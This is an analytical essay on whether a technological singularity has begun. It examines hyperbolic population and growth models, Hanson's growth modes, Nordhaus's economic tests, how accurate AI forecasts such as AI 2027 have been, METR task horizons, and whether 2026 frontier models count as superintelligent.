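For more than thirty years, world population was higher than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

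The world population's actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the rate given by the formula kept rising, to 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but the actual population remained larger than the formula's for about twenty more years. *End of the world in 2026?* compares population sizes, so it dates the break to around 2000.

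The same article attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources, but the world did not run out of food. Women had fewer children, about five each on average in the early 1960s and a little over two today. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would bring the average family down to just above two children. They suggested laws and heavy taxes on large families as possible means, but in most countries the birth rate fell without either.

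The model had to fail in any case, well before the date when it reached infinity. By the start of 2025, it implied a growth rate of 53% a year, which would have required every woman, whatever her age, to have more than one baby a year. When a fitted curve reaches infinity at some date, we can safely conclude that the model will stop working before then.

The date was also less certain than the margin of 5.5 years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve reaching infinity in about 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, fits the data reasonably well too.

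### Whether the trend ended in the 1960s

Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity. In his account, more people had produced more technology, which supported more people. The machines of the industrial revolution partly made up for slower population growth, but the process that turned growth into more researchers still slowed. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who builds mathematical models of world history, also dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to the 1960s and early 1970s.

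Population stopped following the old trend of accelerating growth about half a century ago, and output may have stopped long before that. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes economic growth as roughly constant since 1900. The old trend therefore doesn't support the claim that the singularity has begun.

AI could restart the acceleration. Alexander suggests it might turn money into researchers, which would replace the missing population growth. Coefficient Giving describes a similar loop for the whole economy, in which capital does the work of people and the extra output pays for more capital. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He concludes only that this slowdown might end too, and the history doesn't support a much stronger claim.

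### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who pressed Vinge for precise claims in 1998, proposed that history contains several periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last, instead of one continuous acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted two such models to estimates of world output since two million BC. One is a sum of four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, uses three and allows neighbouring growth modes to either help or replace each other.

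| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Began to dominate | Doubling time, preferred model | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average. Hanson's best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison slightly favors the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. The early data are also weak. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population figures that were themselves guesses.

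Hanson then asked how fast the economy would grow in a new mode if it sped up growth by as much as an earlier one had. His preferred model gave doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. But his estimates varied widely between versions. In a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had given a range of one month to four years, and in December 2000 he wrote of a doubling time in days.

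The preferred model has predicted poorly so far. It placed the world halfway through a slow transition to output that doubles every 6.3 years, or grows about 12% a year. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

Hanson points out that a new growth mode could exist on a small scale well before it affected total growth. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In its first year, it adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to total growth, too little for economists to notice. After a little over ten years, it is as large as the rest of the economy.

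### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart plots milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, instead of people or money. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the other shows how long the next one took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line, so milestones seem to come faster and faster closer to the present.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen the milestones arbitrarily. The choice alone could produce the line. Suppose somebody picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are then 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on, each a tenth of the one before, and the points form a straight line whatever the events were. Someone who chose events the same way in 1900 would have drawn the same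 line, with the milestones crowding together just before 1900. The technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that Kurzweil's chart would seem to lead to the present whenever someone drew it.

Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from other sources, which showed much the same pattern. This answers the charge that he chose events to suit himself. But people generally know and care more about recent events than ancient ones, so the compilers could easily share the same bias. Population and output are better evidence of acceleration, because nobody has to decide which people or goods are important enough to count.

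### A singularity that is already over

Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, claims that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the close of 1918. He argues that the nineteenth century had each feature people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, people's lives changed profoundly, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. Markets and bureaucracies were the expected vast, inhuman systems for processing information.

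The growth data give fairly good support to Shalizi's claim that the singularity has already happened, which he introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion". In Hanson's four-exponential model, the doubling time fell from 860 years under farming to 15 under industry. No later change in the data is nearly as large, so someone judging by growth alone would have to place the singularity at the shift to industry rather than in 2026.

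The end date of 1918 is harder to defend. DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, divides the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns of later life. On his dates, the change ended almost a century after 1918.

Shalizi's singularity could satisfy the prediction definition, since he says that even geniuses failed at long-range extrapolation. It does not satisfy the superintelligence definition, because he writes that markets and bureaucracies calculate ceaselessly but "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A huge and lasting rise in growth can therefore happen without any greater-than-human mind, so growth data alone can't show that one exists.

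### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus asked in a 2021 paper whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which advances in computing and AI would make economic growth rise rapidly. He mainly argued that rapid progress in computing affects the whole economy only if computing also becomes a larger part of it.

Suppose that the price of computing halves. If companies then buy 1.5 times as much, they spend 25% less on it, and its share of the economy shrinks even though it has improved. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50% more. Only in the second case could computing gradually come to dominate the economy and raise total growth towards its own rate.

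Nordhaus proposed six signs to look for:

- capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labour;
- productivity growth is rising;
- a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital;
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an increasing rate;
- information technology makes up a rising share of capital;
- more and more productivity growth escapes the official accounts.

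Only two of his six tests passed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity. The other four tests failed or gave ambiguous results, and he concluded that the economic singularity was not near.

His data came from before the present generation of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates twelve indicators every month, including some of his. It leaves out capital per unit of output because an automated economy might eventually need less of it, so it's unclear whether a rise or a fall would be a sign of a singularity. These were its ratings on 1 July 2026.

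| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

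The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Its two strong ratings are weaker than they sound. An indicator is rated strong if it exceeds 95% of the values the Lab would expect if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A slow rise that began long before modern AI can pass that test, and the Lab says both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. The ratings can also change easily. An earlier edition from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as neutral, with the same written explanation that now accompanies the mild rating.

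Even twelve strong ratings would not show that a superintelligence existed, because the Lab is looking for an economy that no longer needs human labour to grow, and enough machines of ordinary ability might produce such an economy.

### Productivity in 2025

The most promising recent figure comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab. He estimates that American productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its 1.4% average over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes companies are starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI.

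The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*, gives a different estimate of productivity growth for the year: about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of about 2% and far below the gains during the internet boom. It also cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that investment in data centres and similar capital accounted for about 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Building data centres adds to output even if nobody has yet become more productive by using them. Brynjolfsson's own lab still rated labour productivity as neutral in July 2026.

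Even the higher estimate is far below the growth people expect from a singularity. At 2.7% a year, output per hour would double in 26 years, compared with 50 years at 1.4%. Economists who write about "explosive" growth from AI often mean more than 30% a year, which would double world output in less than three years.

Brynjolfsson cautions that confirming a long-term trend will take several more periods of sustained growth. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that productivity growth in any one year typically differs from its underlying average by 1.3 percentage points, the same as the gap between 1.4% and 2.7%. An average over n years then has a typical error of 1.3/√n points, so it takes four years of data for the gap to be twice as large as the error. If AI had raised growth by only half as much, economists would need 16 years of data to pass the same test.

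## How well AI progress has been forecast

Forecasts of AI test results can often be checked within months, while economists may need many years to confirm a change in productivity growth. The track record of these AI forecasts is the most direct evidence for or against the prediction definition. It includes some large errors, mostly from underestimating AI. But forecasters make large errors about many subjects, so such errors alone don't show that foresight has failed.

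### Forecasts of test results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are known so far.

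AI did much better on four tests than superforecasters and experts had expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that contest and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

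Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology by at least as much as they underestimated progress in AI. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much. A large forecasting error is therefore not by itself evidence of a singularity. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.

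The Forecasting Research Institute now also regularly surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked for the best score any AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the median expert's 2026 forecast amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five.

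In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's task horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's long-run average but slower than the recent pace.

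Another group did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mainly by the website AI Digest, predicted how far AI would progress by the end of that year. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
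|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
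| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants predicted two or three. The one-year forecasters also belonged to a group that expected fast progress, and would probably have done badly if AI had stalled. Still, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

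### How AI 2027 has fared

The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence in 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by comparing how far each quantity moved with how far the scenario said it would move. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Across all categories, they put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average of the fifteen individual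 predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, which Kokotajlo summarized as 75%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress was catching up with the scenario, because they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores.

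At 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, an event that the scenario places one year away takes 16 months. A government that had planned around the scenario would have prepared too early, but for roughly the right things. The scenario's account of automated coding in early 2026 held up well, in its authors' judgment. A later part, in which the Chinese state merges the country's AI projects, had not come true by August. The scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

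Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, has a similar record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got most of it right, though American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he predicted, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*. Two scenarios from the same forecaster are a small sample, and people had reason to remember the first because it did well.

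### Are trends easier to forecast than events?

These results suggest that people can forecast smooth trends in AI capability fairly well but are much worse at forecasting particular events and effects on society, though the record has exceptions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best example of a smooth trend. Its highest score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and Lifland and colleagues still used 15 in August 2026. But Epoch AI found that the index had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Extending the earlier trend for two years would have given a forecast about 14 points too low, which is nearly a year's progress at the new rate. The rate has been steady since the change, but that doesn't help predict whether it will change again.

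Forecasters have also badly misjudged some smooth trends. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a well-known model to estimate when AI would transform the world. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes Alexander's review of the model, which says that she came close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 200% annual growth produces a 243-fold improvement, compared with 3.7-fold at 30%.

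Revenue, one of AI's effects on society, also follows a trend. The 2025 forecasters underestimated it by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI notes that even with the correct figure, the threefold growth some of them assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. If that rough relationship holds, an error of four points, or about three months of progress, changes predicted revenue by a factor of 10^(4/15), or about 1.8. Small errors in predicting capability can therefore cause large errors in predicting its effects, even when forecasters understand how the two are connected.

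Forecasts of events are harder to assess because each event happens only once. The 2025 forecasters gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. These results provide no evidence of skill, but three related questions can't show that people are bad at forecasting events.

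Forecasting questions can also exclude events very similar to the ones they describe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, but it was very close to what the question described and came years before 2030.

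A forecast's accuracy seems to depend more on how far ahead it looks and how good the past data are than on whether it concerns capabilities or society. Forecasters can extend a published series of past test scores, but in 2025 they had hardly any such series for public worry about AI.

### Dates for human-level AI and the singularity

Dated forecasts of human-level AI have a long record of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The dates Good and Yudkowsky gave for the events they predicted have also passed. Vinge's range runs to 2030, and Kurzweil's date is 2045. Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's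 up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6%.

Surveys give later dates. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
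| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The researchers' median forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved it 69 years later. Answers that depend so heavily on wording are weak evidence of when the event will happen. The surveys also include a few shorter-term forecasts that people can check. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023.

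On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make and score forecasts, the median date for the first general AI was around the middle of the century at the start of 2022. By spring 2023 it had fallen to the early 2030s, and it was still there in mid-2026. Those forecasters changed their minds sharply once and then mostly let the years pass, as people do when events go roughly as they expected. (Metaculus's definition is unusual, since the AI must also be able to assemble a complicated model car.)

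Individual forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's dates grew later during 2025, then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date for one coding milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The milestone is an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

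A popular explanation for such dates is that forecasters predict a technology they hope for will arrive just early enough for them to live to see it. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had found that the years in which some of her colleagues expected people to upload their minds into computers matched the years in which those colleagues would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar among people who expected a singularity.

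Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of AI going back to the 1950s. If the law were true, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before each forecaster's expected death, and older forecasters would choose nearer dates. They found no such pattern. Kurzweil's forecast shows that the law is hard to apply, since he would be 97 in 2045 and fits it only if he lives unusually long, as he hopes to.

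Armstrong and Sotala found that many people said AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the recent surveys reflect real evidence or the same habit. The 2023 researchers and the 2026 experts both chose a date 24 years away, which may reflect the habit. But the 2016 researchers chose a date 45 years away, so the habit can't explain all the surveys.

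### When machines make the forecasts

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Cowen's forecast already looks much better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

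In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of predictions about real events. If the leading system, built by Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) also notes that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time.

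ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, and it gives entrants that price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants had done worse than the price and that none had reliably beaten it. Ranking near the top on these questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how they compare with AI, says in *Not So Fast* that AI hasn't equalled them in the company's work for clients, though it calls the sample small.

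On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies calls such tournament results "more like exhibition results". Professional forecasters outscored the bots in Metaculus's direct comparisons in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the four leads could have been due to chance (*AI forecasting in 2026*, 2026). Metaculus (2026) said in February that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

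AI forecasters have achieved these results mainly on questions that resolve within months. They may do worse on the questions planners care about most, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. AI was significantly weaker at conditional forecasts in the institute's tests about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

If machines become the better forecasters, a definition of the singularity based on prediction has to specify whose prediction horizon counts. Horizons already differ widely among humans. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

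It makes more sense to judge what is foreseeable by the best forecast that people can obtain and have reason to trust, even if they can't reproduce the reasoning, than by what they can foresee without machines. Computers produce our weather forecasts, and nobody thinks that next Thursday's weather lies beyond a singularity because a person couldn't work it out unaided. By this standard, better AI could delay the singularity by improving forecasts faster than it speeds up change.

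The date would still depend on the observer, as Bostrom argued in 1997. The Hindustan Times article says one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If he kept his best forecasts to himself, the singularity would arrive later for him than for the people betting against him.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers whether the best human forecasters are already near a basic limit on how predictable the world is, or whether AI will go far past them. If the best humans are near the limit, AI will make good forecasts cheaper but won't extend them much further ahead. Faster change would then shorten the prediction horizon, with little to offset it.

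### What a collapse of foresight would look like

Forecasts up to about three years ahead have been wrong in ordinary ways. Forecasters mostly erred in one direction on AI tests, a bias they can correct, and those who looked one year ahead did better than those who looked further. There is too little data to judge longer forecasts. A good short-term record also doesn't tell us whom to trust about the long term, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on the risks of the coming century. The experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

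Hanson's 1998 test requires asking similar questions every year, always the same distance ahead, which would reveal a collapse in forecasting accuracy. Forecasters would answer each question with a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. If the ranges were accurate and 20 questions were unrelated, about two results should fall outside them, and six or more would do so only about 1% of the time. But questions about AI are related, since a single breakthrough can upset many forecasts at once, so one bad year would prove little.

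Several years of bad forecasts in a row would be strong evidence of a singularity, especially if forecasters kept widening their ranges and still missed. Simple extensions of past trends and the best AI forecasters would also have to fail, since otherwise people could forecast well again by switching methods. Forecasts should fail on subjects such as employment and energy use too, since a singularity is supposed to change more than AI test scores. Forecasters could avoid misses by making their ranges too wide to be useful, so anyone running the test would have to track both the width of the ranges and the number of misses. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

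## Whether anything that exists already counts as a superintelligence

AI has repeatedly passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected, and by November 2026 it had passed some that hardly any human could. Under the superintelligence definition, these results matter only if one of the systems behind them, or something else that already exists, is a mind greater than any human's. The newest AI models are the obvious candidates. Some writers think that companies, markets or networks of people and machines met this standard long ago.

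### The strongest evidence

AI's best results are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It went on to solve the last problem that had defeated every AI. (Epoch AI had corrected the set in June and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two percentages don't come from quite the same test.)

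On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported a larger claim in *AI #196*, a weekly survey of AI news. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Zvi was passing on news and had not checked the proof himself. Lean makes a hidden gap in the reasoning unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof is correct, a person and an AI together solved a problem that had been open since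 1859.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to ordinary quickness, because a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Live Science reported that the best score on 24 July was 30.2%. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare companies on equal terms. It scored 99.9% the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. People can solve all of the games, so even a perfect score would only show that AI had caught up with people on them.

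Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions from many subjects. No single person could come near that score, because nobody has studied all the subjects. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the model also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A security model from OpenAI found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser (PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

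### Why task horizons no longer settle much

METR's task horizon looks like a better measure of general ability, since it puts many kinds of work on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to an AI system's successes and failures. One can write the curve as

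p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the task horizon at 50% success, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a task horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, the logistic curve through both points has a steepness b of about 0.84 and puts the horizon at 99% success at about four minutes. A few faulty tasks could distort this extrapolation, but it shows that a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success is far from doing 16 hours' work dependably.

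METR can locate the midpoint of the curve only if the system fails enough of its tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded at so many of the longest tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Even for the older Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the likely range was 2.3 times the central estimate. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had already warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete.

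On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that AI remains weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

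In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares task horizons projected from benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He concludes that the projections greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. He adds that the gap is widening, because the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew much more slowly in OpenAI's internal records than in the projections from June to October. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing different tasks, since employees' instructions are vaguer than those in a test, but a superintelligence ought to cope with vague instructions.

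A longer task horizon wouldn't prove superintelligence. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a person, so its scale can't include a task that no person could do. A system with a task horizon of ten years might be extremely reliable but have only ordinary human ability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of greater-than-human ability, because there is no human completion time for it.

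### Where the best systems still fall short

In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). That standard is far below "the best human performance".

METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does see progress, rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

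OpenAI's figures show how much ability varies within one profession. By October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI calls the benefit "jagged" and says people remain central to its research.

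Models' abilities are also uneven across fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering.

Reliability is another weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). On a test scored from −100 to +100 that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, the best model had 54 when Tom's Hardware published *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

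AI is improving at physical work from a low base. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, more than double its predecessor's 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's robot model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though most people who do this job probably make fewer mistakes.

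### What "virtually all" requires

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human in virtually all domains of interest, so a very high average across domains isn't enough. A system a thousand times better than any mathematician would not qualify if a competent office worker could beat it at a large part of ordinary intellectual work.

The number of domains in which a machine surpasses people depends on how the domains are divided. Mathematicians' standard classification has 63 main branches, so a machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics could be counted as ahead in 63 domains or in one. Bostrom gives no official list, but any sensible list would include planning, judgement, factual recall and daily office work, which are the areas of the shortfalls above.

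People disagree about whether superintelligence requires physical skill. Bostrom defines superintelligence as a kind of intellect, so a mind with no body could qualify. If that mind could also plan movements, any clumsiness caused by a poor robot arm would be a limit of the arm, not of the intellect. Current systems are still learning to plan movements, so their physical failures can't yet be attributed to hardware alone.

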